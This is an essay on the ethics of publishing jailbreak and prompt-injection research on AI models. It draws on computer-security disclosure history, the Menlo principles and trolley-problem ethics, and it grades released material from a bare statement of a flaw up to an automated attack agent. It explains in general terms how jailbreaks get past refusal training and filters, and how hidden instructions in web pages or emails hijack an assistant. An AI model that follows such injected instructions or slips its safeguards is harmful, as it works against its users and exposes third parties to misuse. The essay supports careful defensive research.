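# The ethics of documenting attacks that manipulate AI systems

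## What manipulating an AI system means, and where disclosure norms came from

AI manipulation is the practice of using an AI system's inputs to make it act against the limits set by its developer or operator. (The phrase is also used, separately, for AI systems that influence people.) Researchers study successful attempts, and many publish their findings. This creates an ethical problem, because an account that helps a developer strengthen a system may also help others get around its limits. Computer security researchers have argued over the same problem since the late 1980s, and they developed customs about whom to tell about a flaw, in how much detail, and when. AI researchers borrowed these customs and much of the vocabulary, but the customs are harder to apply to AI models because their weaknesses differ from software bugs.

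### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injections

These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to try to stop a model from giving harmful help. One common kind is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it declines requests for, say, help with a weapon. Another is a filter, a separate program that checks the user's messages and the model's answers and can block either. Developers often use both, so that a request that gets past one still has to pass the other.

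A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The person who uses it is the model's own user, who wants an answer that the developer decided to withhold. A universal jailbreak is much more serious because it works across a wide range of harmful requests.

With prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's request. This can happen because the request and the document reach the model in much the same form, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. This matters for publication because users who are warned that their assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection can protect themselves, for instance by disconnecting it from their mailbox for a while,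 whereas ordinary users can do little about a jailbreak.

### What a case study records

A case study is a written account of one successful attack. It records the target model and version, the safeguards in place, the kind of weakness, the result, and how the developer or operator responded. It can do this without including the prompts used in the attack. Some case studies come with a proof of concept, which is the smallest demonstration that a flaw is real. Some come with an attack tool, which is software that produces or runs attacks with little skill or effort from its user.

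Academics write many of these accounts, usually as papers, and often test several companies' models at once. Developers write about their own models, using logs and inside knowledge, but they have an obvious interest in how the accounts make them look. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, sometimes before release, when they depend on the developer for access. Hobbyists post on forums and social media for fun or reputation, and most have signed no agreement about what they may publish.

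### Private reporting and the revolt against it

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected many defence and research computers on the early internet. Within days, two people who had worked on the response sent a confidential memo to the head of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, recommending a team on duty around the clock. One of them later told Communications of the ACM that the worm was the point "when scale overtook trust". That December, DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), with a coordination centre (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Besides responding to emergencies, the team was to help researchers find and repair security flaws, because no single organisation could keep experts on every kind of system.

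Anyone who found a flaw could report it privately to CERT, whose staff verified it, alerted the vendor (the company behind the product) and published the details once a fix existed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that vendors had no reason to hurry because CERT would not publish before there was a fix. He added that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and that many flaws went unfixed for years.

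System administrators, for their part, complained that the advisories contained too little information. Corey (1994) wrote in *Pro Disclosure* that CERT's notices often left him wondering what the bug was. People who ran modified versions of a program could not tell from such a notice whether they were at risk.

Corey was writing on Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin had started in November 1993 and whose policy was to publish flaws regardless of what the vendor did. This practice, called full disclosure, means publishing a flaw in detail as early as possible, whether or not anyone has fixed it. In the same discussion, Simmons (1994) agreed that once many people are exploiting a bug, keeping it from administrators stops being well-intentioned foolishness and becomes irresponsible and destructive, though he still thought CERT was worth having for a different purpose. By February 2000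 Bugtraq had more than 40,000 subscribers, and its moderator, Elias Levy, said that full disclosure had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one in ten years, according to ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*. The hackers who brought about this change also stood to gain professionally. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* traces how open publication helped the underground of the 1990s win acceptance as employable security experts.

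### The case for each position

Schneier described the dispute in terms both sides could accept, using a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. The danger rises when someone discovers the flaw, rises again as word spreads, and jumps when somebody writes a program that exploits it automatically, because people with no skill can then exploit it too. It falls when the vendor issues a patch (a correction to the software), but never to zero, because many users don't install it. Schneier called the area under the curve the window of exposure. Both sides want that area to be small, but those who favour secrecy try to keep the danger low, while those who favour publication try to shorten the time it lasts.

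The best argument for full disclosure is economic. Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (2007), observed that a flaw mostly hurts a software company's customers rather than the company, so the company treats it as a public relations problem. Publication makes that problem acute, which gives the company a reason to fix the flaw. By his account, when researchers announced a flaw without details, vendors called it theoretical and did nothing. Secrecy also protects users only if attackers cannot find the flaw themselves, and they often can.

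Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, made the opposing case after a year of destructive worms. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed out that all five worms he named exploited flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and that some reused the published code down to the file names. He argued that an administrator doesn't need to know how a flaw works to install the patch, any more than a person with a headache needs to know how to cause one before taking an aspirin. Publication hadn't frightened users into protecting themselves either. Vendors had issued the patches before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had applied them.

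The copied file names are good evidence that the worms' writers used the published code, but they don't show whether those writers would have managed without it. Culp himself allowed that some were quite smart. He objected mainly to researchers publishing instructions for exploiting a flaw, rather than to when they published. In his example the patches already existed, so a longer delay before the announcements would probably have changed little. He was content for researchers to publish which products a flaw affected, what damage it could do and how users could protect themselves.

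On that point Culp and Schneier disagreed less than their tone suggests. Unlike Culp, Schneier wanted researchers to be free to publish demonstration code, but he called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute exploits that anyone could use. He also favoured giving the vendor a few weeks' notice.

Coordinated disclosure grew from this common ground as a compromise. The finder of a flaw first reports it to the party that can fix it, then publishes after an agreed period, called an embargo, during which those who know of the flaw keep it from the public. CERT/CC (2000) had already adopted a firm version, under which it would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch existed. It would publish sooner if the flaw was being actively exploited, and later if the fix required "hard" changes, such as revising a technical standard. It would not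 distribute exploits, because in its experience few people benefit from them compared with the number harmed by attackers who use them.

The argument for this arrangement is that it keeps most of the pressure of full disclosure while sparing users much of the exposure. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw, and attackers who didn't already know about it learn of it when a patch is, ideally, available. Schneier accepted this in 2007, but said the arrangement works only as long as the researcher can credibly threaten to publish, a condition that supporters of coordination sometimes leave out. If the vendor can extend the embargo at will, the researcher loses that threat and the arrangement becomes the same as the old private reporting.

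For some years the usual name for coordinated disclosure was "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) dropped the word "responsible" in the hope of ending a dispute that the company thought got in the way of protecting customers. A companion post, Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), acknowledged that each side believed its approach kept users safest. Fixed deadlines have since become common. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, gives vendors 90 days. The dispute has not fully ended. When Bugtraq, which went inactive in 2021, returned under new ownership in August 2026, Jeff Moss, the founder of the DEF CON hacker conference, welcomed it by again raising the question of full or coordinated disclosure.

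### GPT-2 and the borrowed vocabulary

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible prose, but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It described this "staged release" as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced the term "responsible disclosure" to computer security and found that OpenAI's critics also drew on ideas from that field.

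A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, and published the code with the research. Using arguments like those made on Bugtraq, the team said that malicious actors would build such a model anyway, that defenders need to know the attack, and that security based on concealment does not last. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he later published his own team's model in full, he argued that they were dangerous and that defenders therefore needed access to them, as in information security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so he considered usual for a software flaw.

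The analogy with software disclosure was loose. A security researcher who delays publication gives a vendor time to write a patch, but GPT-2 had no bug to patch and OpenAI had no vendor to notify. OpenAI was releasing a capability in stages, and the weakness a misuser would exploit was people's habit of trusting text that reads as if a person wrote it. Shevlane and Dafoe's main objection was that such social habits are useful and slow to change, so publication helps defenders less than it does in software. They gave the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. A patch can't fix the custom of recognising people by their voices. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

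Jailbreaks and prompt injections fit the security vocabulary better than GPT-2 did, because they exploit a weakness in a product that a company can usually do something about. But Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about what people might do with AI, not about flaws in the models themselves, so their conclusion doesn't carry over without further argument.

### How a model weakness differs from a software bug

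Coordinated disclosure depends on software flaws being fixable. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. The flaw usually comes from a mistake at an identifiable place in the code.

A model's susceptibility to jailbreaks comes from its weights, the very large number of numerical settings that training adjusts together, rather than from a faulty line of code. A developer who receives a report can train the model further or tighten a filter. Either may stop the reported prompt but leave a close variant working, and a filter that is too strict also blocks legitimate users. Fixes are also harder to check than in conventional software. Schneier regarded demonstration code as the only way to verify that a vendor's patch had worked, but rerunning the original prompt on a model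 shows only that this prompt now fails.

Security researchers have encountered flaws without a patch before. In 2003, one researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which a single key opens every door in a building. He wrote that no simple and completely effective remedy existed short of replacing the system. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He had followed the disclosure customs of computer security, but fixing this flaw meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

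A second difference is that the same weakness tends to appear in several companies' models. Developers train them by similar methods on similar text, so a jailbreak that works on one may work on its rivals. CERT/CC describes an early form of this problem in the web edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). Its staff had issued a notice about all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker could make any of them misclassify an input by altering it in the right way. The staff could not say whom to notify, because the inventors of the method had not deployed it in anybody's product and there was no list of the companies that had.

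Few developers make the leading language models, and software offers precedents for handling flaws that several companies' products share. The finders of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the design of widely used processors, kept them under embargo for seven months while the makers prepared. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which most vendors of the 1990s could not do with their software. A company that has released its model's weights for download can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have.

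An attack on a model may work only some of the time, or only in part. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may be refused on one try and answered on the next. The answer may be incomplete, wrong, or no better than what a search engine would find. Two teams can report different success rates for the same attack because they allowed different numbers of attempts or defined a harmful answer differently.

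Repairs can also be partial. Suppose a developer cuts an attack's success rate from nine tries in ten to one in ten. That will discourage a casual user, but someone prepared to try thirty times still has about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the tries are independent. A software embargo normally ends when the patch is ready, but here the researcher and the developer first have to agree on how low a rate would count as a fix. The reporting channels that AI companies have since opened have not settled that question.

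## Why researchers study attacks that succeeded

People who report a software flaw usually want it fixed, and that is enough to justify the report. A jailbreak may have no complete fix, so researchers who write one up need other reasons for the work. Some of the reasons they give justify looking for the attack, some justify telling the developer, and only a few justify telling the public.

### What the arguments support

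The most familiar argument is that defenders can't fix a weakness they don't know about. Carlini, who has spent his career finding flaws in computer systems and lately in AI models, makes this argument in *Why I attack* (2024). He adds that security has no standard test, because a safeguard has to withstand attacks designed specifically against it. A developer therefore can't establish that a new safeguard is sound by running a fixed list of old attacks. Few people want to do the work of designing new ones. By his own count, Carlini has co-authored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a classifier err) than everyone else in the field combined.

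Private reporting has worked for him more than once. When he and his colleagues found a way to copy part of a commercial language model, OpenAI changed its service before they published. When they showed that a stranger could cheaply corrupt image collections used to train some models, the collections' owners added checks, again before publication. In both cases the defenders could act because the researchers had contacted them, so the argument supports testing and reporting. To justify publication, a researcher also has to show that other defenders need the information and can't be reached privately. That can be true of AI models, as it was of the classifiers in CERT/CC's notice.

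The best reason to publish a successful attack is that a single case can expose a whole class of weaknesses. For his first research paper, Carlini and his future doctoral supervisor examined popular extensions for the Chrome browser and found that more than half were open to attack. They let the developers fix the flaws first, then published because repairing those extensions would not stop other programmers from making the same mistake. For a chatbot, the equivalent lesson might be that filters of a certain design miss a certain kind of harmful answer. Readers can learn that from an explanation of why the safeguard failed, without seeing the prompts. But they need evidence from more than one model, because a jailbreak that works on one model shows a weakness only in that model.

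Another argument is that people who depend on a safeguard have a right to know how well it protects them. Carlini reasoned roughly this way when he helped break Glaze, a tool from Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago that alters artists' images so that AI models learn badly from them. Artists can't recall images they have already posted, so a better version released later would not protect those images. Carlini sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors but didn't wait for a fix, because each day of delay meant more artists would trust a defence that did not work.

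Unlike those artists, chatbot users lose little when a stranger jailbreaks the model they use. The likely victims are other people, such as the targets of a fraud, who may never have used the chatbot and can't protect themselves by giving it up. The right to know therefore matters most for those who make decisions on other people's behalf, such as a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils or a government deciding whether to accept a developer's assurances. They need to know which requests get through, how often, and how much effort it takes. The public doesn't need the prompts themselves, though an auditor might.

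Independent researchers also argue that developers have reasons to understate failures. Schneier made this argument about software vendors, and a company that sells access to a model has the same incentive. Some companies go further than understatement. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, recall a lawsuit that kept a paper out of the USENIX Security conference in 2013, though it appeared two years later. Van hamme, however, in *Jailbreaking*, an article for the security company Blue41, claims that AI companies do not care about jailbreaks, and says he cannot entirely disagree with them. Somebody outside the company has to check in either case, because a company that doesn't care has less reason to look for failures, even if it also has less to hide.

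None of this measures how often AI developers play down a failure, and outside researchers have interests of their own. In *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) describe the pressure to publish, win tenure and deliver on grants, and note that these incentives can conflict with ethics. A dramatic failure also makes a better paper than a modest one. The argument therefore supports independent studies whose methods others can check, but it gives no reason to believe a researcher's figures over a developer's when neither discloses their methods.

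The claim that attackers already know about a flaw differs from the other arguments for publishing because it only lowers the estimate of harm and offers no benefit. Carlini gives an example in which another researcher independently discovered his method of copying part of a model and published it a week after he did. But that is one case, and it involves a researcher who published, not an attacker. Kohno and colleagues list what a researcher would have to know to use the argument with confidence: whether all the likely attackers know about the flaw, how likely the others are to find it, and whether publication would make those who know about it more comfortable using it. Researchers can seldom answer these questions, and people make the claim more confidently than the evidence about attackers' knowledge justifies.

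Van hamme argued that attackers gain little from a successful jailbreak because it mostly yields information that search engines, textbooks and online communities already provide. He expected this to change as models became more capable and autonomous, since they would do more damage when their safeguards failed. He concluded that researchers should learn how safeguards fail before that happens. This is a fair reason to start early, but whether a jailbreak gives an attacker anything useful depends on what the model can do, so researchers have to reassess this with each new model.

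### The Menlo principles and one imagined study

Researchers with a good reason to study a jailbreak still have to decide how to treat the people the study could affect. *The Menlo Report* (Kenneally and Dittrich, 2012), a widely used guide in computer security, sets out four ethical principles that a working group had discussed over sixteen months with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. Three of them come from the Belmont Report of 1979, the standard American guide to research on human subjects, and the fourth is new.

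The group departs from earlier practice mainly on which studies need scrutiny. American rules on human subjects apply when a researcher obtains data about a living person by interacting with them, or obtains private information that identifies them. A researcher who types prompts into a chatbot may do neither, so a university's ethics board could reasonably decide that it has nothing to review. Kenneally and Dittrich ask instead whether the research could harm people, including people who take no part in it.

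Suppose a university team starts with examples that hobbyists posted on a forum and finds a universal jailbreak for a popular chatbot. The team pays five students to try the jailbreak on several hundred harmful requests, and about half the requests get through. The team now wants to publish a case study.

Respect for Persons means that people take part voluntarily, after hearing the risks, and that researchers also consider people who are affected by the work without taking part. The five students need to know beforehand that they will read disturbing answers. They must be free to stop without penalty, which is harder to guarantee if a team member also marks their coursework. The hobbyists are not subjects in the usual sense, but their posts may identify them. Kenneally and Dittrich warn that an ethics board might not treat data as public just because anyone can read it, so the team should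 ask before quoting a post with its author's username.

Beneficence means maximising probable benefits and minimising probable harms, after a systematic assessment of both. It doesn't require the team to remove every risk. Kenneally and Dittrich insist on weighing the risks to individuals against the benefit to society, so the team can't count its own publication as a benefit. They list malicious actors among the parties whose interests a researcher must understand, because these people read published research, and the harm they do with it can outweigh the good the researchers intended. Our team would therefore report the jailbreak to the developer, store the harmful answers securely and delete them when it no longer needs them. It would stop testing once it had enough successes to establish the result. It should also know whom to call if the prompts leak.

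Kenneally and Dittrich discuss publishing vulnerabilities under the heading of justice, which concerns who carries the burdens and who gets the benefits. They observe that the balance changes over time, since malicious actors may exploit a flaw faster than well-meaning ones can repair it. In the imagined study, the developer pays for the repair and outsiders bear the risk of misuse, while the team gets a paper. Justice would be a reason against publishing on a date that suits a conference deadline if the developer needed another month. If the jailbreak also works on rival chatbots, telling only one company would leave people exposed to misuse of the others.

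The added principle, Respect for Law and Public Interest, requires researchers to find out which laws apply, to be open about their methods and results, and to answer for what they do. The team has to check the chatbot's terms of use as well as the law on computer access. Openness is harder, because the fullest account of the method would include the prompts. The team can still be largely open without them by publishing the model's version, the number of attempts, the kinds of request, its definition of a harmful answer and a statement of what it has withheld. Approval from the ethics board would not be enough on its own. Kenneally and Dittrich caution that boards often lack the expertise to see the risk in a computing study, and they hold researchers responsible for pointing it out.

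The principles help a team identify people it might have forgotten. They're less helpful when they conflict, as openness and the avoidance of harm do here. Kenneally and Dittrich deliberately adopted the Belmont framework without exploring alternatives, and they don't rank the four principles, so a team that has applied them all may still not know whether to publish.

### Security trolley problems

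Kohno and colleagues, two computer security researchers and a philosopher, studied how people disagree about the ethics of security research. The security researchers had sat on conference committees that could not agree whether a submitted paper was ethical. They suspected that some members were weighing harms against benefits while others were thinking about rights, and that neither group had noticed the difference. The same difference appears in the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an operator diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

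The paper compares two families of moral theory. Consequentialism holds that the right action is the one with the best results, and the paper uses a version that measures results by people's well-being. Deontology holds that an action is right if it fulfils the duties people owe one another, and those duties correspond to rights. The paper simplifies by treating rights as absolute. It then constructs cases in which the decision-maker has only two options, the facts are certain, and the two theories give opposite answers.

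In one scenario, researchers discover a flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can update the software. Patients still have the device, and doctors are still implanting it in new patients. The authors stipulate that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if everyone knows about it, and that publishing it would teach the security field nothing. If the researchers told only doctors, word would get out, so they must tell everyone or no one.

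The consequentialist tells no one about the flaw. The device adds ten years to a patient's life, and some patients who heard of the flaw would refuse the device or have it removed. Others would keep it and live in fear of an attack that will never come. If most patients would prefer not to know, staying silent also satisfies more of their preferences. Disclosure has no benefit that makes up for the lost years, because the case rules out any attack it could prevent.

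The rights-based reasoner tells everyone, because patients have a right to informed consent and can't exercise it when researchers hide a known defect in the device. This holds even if most patients would rather not know and the truth will lead some of them to choose badly. The two reasoners agree on every fact, but only the consequentialist thinks the researchers may make a decision for patients because the patients will be better off.

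Kohno and colleagues acknowledge that the clean split between consequentialist and rights-based reasoning depends on the stipulation that nobody will exploit the flaw. If disclosure could lead to attacks, the consequentialist would have to estimate how likely attacks are with and without it. The rights-based reasoner would also have to consider the rights of patients whose implants were attacked because of the disclosure.

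A jailbreak also differs from the implant in that most of the danger comes from the working details, rather than from the news that a flaw exists. This makes the conflict easier to manage. A team can tell the public that a safeguard failed, and how often, while withholding the prompts, which largely satisfies both reasoners. They would still have smaller disagreements. For instance, a developer might argue that the announcement alone will encourage people to look for the method, and a consequentialist would have to take that seriously.

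The paper also applies the same two theories to a series of disclosure cases with different facts. In the simplest, both theories tell the researcher to inform the manufacturer before the public. In the next, the company would use the warning to block publication in court and would never write a patch, so informing it first leaves users worst off. In others, the researcher doesn't know whether the company would respond this way, or the company would sue while also fixing the flaw. Arguments about publishing a jailbreak often resemble these cases more than the implant case, because the parties may share values but disagree about what the developer will do.

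Kohno and colleagues don't say which theory is correct, but they suggest a procedure they call ethics modelling. Researchers list everyone a decision could affect and what each of them stands to lose or gain. For each option, they then record the benefits and harms, and the rights it would uphold or violate, both if attackers appear and if they don't. Kohno and colleagues also warn against choosing an outcome first and then finding the theory that justifies it. This is tempting here because a researcher who wants to publish can appeal to the public's right to know when the likely consequences look bad, and to the likely consequences when publishing would conflict with somebody else's rights.

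### Whether a defensive purpose is enough

Most researchers who publish attack studies say they want to make systems safer. Critics reply that a defensive purpose doesn't determine a study's effects, since a fraudster can use a published prompt whatever the researcher intended. The critics are plainly right about this. Good intentions may affect how much we blame the researcher if things go wrong, but they don't prevent misuse.

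Carlini admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles, and that people who dedicate themselves to doing good are better than he is. He wrote his essay because Zhao had, as he understood it, accused him of not caring whether his work improved security. He replies that he discloses his findings carefully, whatever his reasons for looking for them. If a good motive can't make a harmful publication acceptable, then enjoying the work can't make a useful one wrong, so ethical scrutiny should focus on the researcher's conduct.

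Carlini decides when to publish by asking how patchable the flaw is. If the system's owner can repair it, he thinks the researcher should wait. He gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with a flaw that exposed some of ChatGPT's training text. If nobody can repair it, he favours publishing at once, because a delay only lets more people start relying on something broken. He doesn't apply this rule mechanically. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found that he could alter other students' enrolment in a system so old that everyone who had built it had left. He kept quiet for four years. Students had no choice about using the system and no other university was going to adopt it, so publication would have exposed them to harm without helping anybody.

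Jailbreaks fit this rule poorly. They are partly patchable, so they fall somewhere in the middle of his scale. More importantly, the reason for the rule doesn't carry over well. Artists who relied on Glaze were harming their own interests and could stop once they heard the news. The likely victims of a jailbreak can't protect themselves this way when they hear of it early, so the enrolment system is a closer comparison. An unpatchable jailbreak therefore shouldn't automatically be published in full, though there is still a case for telling the public that it exists.

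### Whether another jailbreak paper is worth writing

In April 2025 Rando, a researcher in the field, raised a different objection in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*. He complained that jailbreak research had become a new ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled images on which research groups competed for years to improve their scores. He argued that too many jailbreak papers show only that a slightly altered attack succeeds a few per cent more often against models already known to be vulnerable. He pointed out that researchers still test models with one of the early automated jailbreaks and ignore most of its marginally better successors.

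Rando wants authors to ask whether they will find a new vulnerability or just a better way to exploit an old one. He wants papers that break a defence whose makers claim it is robust, or that examine new kinds of system and the new threats they bring. Moving a known trick to a new fictional setting doesn't qualify. Neither does showing that a small change to an attack defeats the latest patch, because researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

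He published the essay with some replies from colleagues. One was that incremental papers draw people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but thought the same people would achieve more on less crowded problems. Another was that authors judge the importance of their own work poorly and tend to think theirs is the paper worth writing, so reviewers have to help judge it. Some colleagues also suggested that the field was making progress, since systems had become harder to break in practice. He attributed most of that to closed products with many layers, and said that somebody had still broken every system in some way.

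Much of Carlini's work passes Rando's test, even though he encourages readers to take up breaking things. He attacks defences that their designers have presented as sound, and he publishes to expose a class of flaw. Rando thanks him for comments on a draft. The dispute is about the many papers that neither test such defences nor expose a class of flaw, and on those Rando has the stronger argument. A paper that teaches nothing new can still give readers a working method, so its benefit shrinks while its risk may stay the same.

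He is judging academic contributions, however, and a case can be worth recording even if it doesn't merit a paper. Suppose a developer announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, and a researcher finds that a trivial variant still works. A reviewer would learn nothing about language models from this, but the developer needs to know, and so does a customer who bought the product because of the announcement. A private report and a short public note would inform them both. But academics advance their careers by publishing papers, which gives a researcher a reason to present a useful bug report as a discovery.

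### Harms to testers, and perhaps to models

Companies and universities use the term red-teaming for attacking a system in order to test it. The testers have to read what a jailbroken model writes, and they may spend their days trying to obtain descriptions of abuse or violence. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares them with content moderators, who review the worst material that people post online, and with police investigators and emergency workers. Repeated exposure to such material can do psychological harm. Testers also have to think like an attacker and imagine the worst things a person might ask for. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) identifies a distinct harm in this role-playing, since the tester acts as the malicious user and coaxes the material from the model. It treats testers' unmet mental health needs as a workplace safety problem.

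*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* acknowledges that there is little empirical research on testers specifically, though it cites one study in which testers, moderators and data labelers faced similar difficulties. The comparison with moderators is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many testers will suffer or how badly. It does justify inexpensive precautions. The paper lists content warnings, breaks, mood checks, and letting testers opt out or choose topics they can tolerate. Paid testers and students will need some assurance that using these options won't count against them.

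If researchers take precautions like these, the harm to testers isn't a reason to avoid running studies. But it does strengthen Rando's complaint, because testers in a study that repeats earlier findings read the same unpleasant material and very little is learned. A thorough case study can spare people some of that exposure if the next team trusts it enough not to repeat the work.

Some philosophers ask whether tests could also wrong the model. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) attributes to Long, Sebo and Sims (2025), and to Bradley and Saad (2024), the view that safety and AI welfare may conflict. Many standard safety tests deceive the model about its situation, which would be ethically troubling if models turned out to have interests. Nobody has established that current models have interests, and the possible harm to people from an untested safeguard is far less speculative. A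 cautious researcher could still avoid deceptions that a test doesn't need. Any such wrong would occur during the testing, so writing a case study from the logs of a past attack would not add to it.

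## From a written account to a working tool

A researcher who publishes an attack can defend themselves by saying they only described it and did not build a tool. The distinction is real, because someone who reads a description still has work to do before they can attack anything, and a downloadable tool may remove almost all of that work. But researchers can release far more than a description without releasing a finished tool. The imagined university team, for instance, could publish its prompts, its list of several hundred harmful requests, or the script its students used to send them.

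### Seven steps and four measures

This report divides the range from written account to working tool into seven steps: a statement that a flaw exists, a description of its class, a redacted transcript, the full prompts, a reusable template or dataset, code that generates attacks, and a packaged agent that users can aim at any target. These steps are not an established scale, and a single study may release material from several of them.

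Four measures help compare the steps. The first is how much expertise an attacker no longer needs because of the material. The second is how many attempts an attacker can make for the same effort. The third is whether the material works only on the model in the study or on any model the attacker picks. The fourth is whether the material can be adapted to remain useful after the developer responds with a fix.

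When someone discloses only that a flaw exists, customers and officials learn that a safeguard can fail, and attackers learn that a particular model is worth attacking. This may save attackers some wasted effort, but it doesn't reduce the skill they need or help them attack on a larger scale, and it is out of date once the developer has fixed the flaw.

A description of the class of weakness explains which part of a safeguard failed and why. Other developers can use it to check whether their own models share the weakness, but attackers can use it the same way to find more targets. It also remains accurate after the developer has blocked a particular prompt. However, it only slightly reduces the skill an attack requires, because the reader still has to turn the idea into a working attack.

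A researcher may want to redact the prompts, the harmful answer, or both from a transcript of a successful attack. Removing only the answer keeps readers from using its content but leaves the method visible, while removing only the prompts hides the method but leaves the harmful content. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) redacted harmful replies in the files they released for *DoubtProbe*, a paper about a defence against jailbreaks, but included the attack prompts, which came from existing public research. With both redacted, a defender can still see how long the exchange took and how completely the model complied. An attacker may get a clue from the structure of the conversation, but gets nothing to copy or run, and no help attacking other models or the same model after a fix.

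An attacker who has the full prompts only needs to copy and paste them, which is the largest drop in required skill on the ladder. A defender can reproduce the failure exactly and check that a repair stops it. Attacks stay small in scale because somebody still has to enter each prompt, and an attacker can target other models only if the prompts happen to work on them. The prompts also go out of date quickly because the developer can read and block them, though anybody who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them against the old copy.

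A template lets its user insert any request, so one that works can serve many purposes, possibly on several models. A dataset collects hundreds of prompts or harmful requests, and some of the prompts may still work after a fix stops the rest. Defenders value datasets because they let different teams run the same test on different models. Datasets can also be used to build more powerful tools. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a model to write attacks for testing, and took part of its training material from three public datasets that other researchers had released to measure safety.

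Code that generates attacks matters most after a fix, because when the developer blocks one prompt, the user can run the program again to find another. The developer can also use the code to test the fix against variants that nobody has reported. Because the process is automated, users can try far more prompts than they could by hand, and they can often target a different model by changing a setting. They still need enough skill to install the code and interpret its output.

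A packaged agent, a program that plans and carries out a multi-step task on its own, removes most of that remaining work. The user names a target and a goal. A small company without security staff could use one to test a chatbot before buying it, but somebody with a grudge and no expertise could also use one to attack a chatbot. Experienced attackers gain less because they could already manage with the generator.

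The steps that deserve the most hesitation are releasing full prompts, which removes most of the skill an attack requires, and releasing a generator, which removes much of the protection that a fix provides. Releasing a packaged agent mainly lets more people do what the generator already made possible, though it sounds more alarming.

### An article, a framework and two catalogues

Computer security has long had both written accounts of weaknesses and tools for exploiting them. In *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit*, Levy (1996) explained a common error in how programs handle memory and how an intruder could exploit it. The article, published in the hacker magazine *Phrack* under the name Aleph One, became one of the most famous guides to this kind of flaw. To attack a program this way, readers still had to know how to program, find software that contained the error and work out the details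 themselves. But Levy included sample code and some reusable fragments, so the article was not purely a description.

The Metasploit framework, which H. D. Moore first released in 2003, packages knowledge of attacks as software. Users pick a known flaw from a library, choose what the program should do after breaking in, and enter a machine's address. This takes much less skill than working from a written account, and one person can try the same flaw on many machines. Criminals can use the same library. Professional testers use Metasploit openly, because a successful break-in can convince a reluctant manager that a machine is exposed, and a failed one is some evidence that a patch works.

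Levy's article is easier to adapt to new targets than an attack in Metasploit's library, which normally exploits one particular flaw and fails on machines whose owners have installed the patch. A reader who understood the article could look for the same error in programs that nobody had examined. That understanding was also of more lasting use to defenders. The makers of compilers, the programs that translate source code into something a computer can run, later built in protections against the whole class of attack. Over the long run, an account can therefore do more good or harm than a tool, although far fewer people can act on it quickly.

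MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that intruders use against computer networks. A newer catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems and includes case studies. An entry typically explains what attackers do and how defenders might detect or prevent it, but it is a written description and can't be run as a program. Security teams use the entries as a common vocabulary and a checklist.

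Other software carries out the techniques described in the entries. Atomic Red Team, a free library from the security company Red Canary, contains small tests that imitate individual ATT&CK techniques, so administrators can check whether their alarms go off. MITRE publishes Caldera, which runs sequences of techniques automatically. Both normally start from a machine the tester already controls, so they are of little use for attacking strangers. They can still run tests repeatedly and at scale, but they offer much less choice of target. AI researchers could release a similar test program that works only with a model its user administers. If the code were open, a determined person could remove this limit, so it would mostly discourage casual misuse.

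A catalogue can also guide an attacking program directly. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes an AI agent for penetration testing that organises its attacks around ATT&CK. Turning an entry into an attack used to require a programmer, but a system that can interpret the entries may not need one.

### GitHub's rules on exploit code

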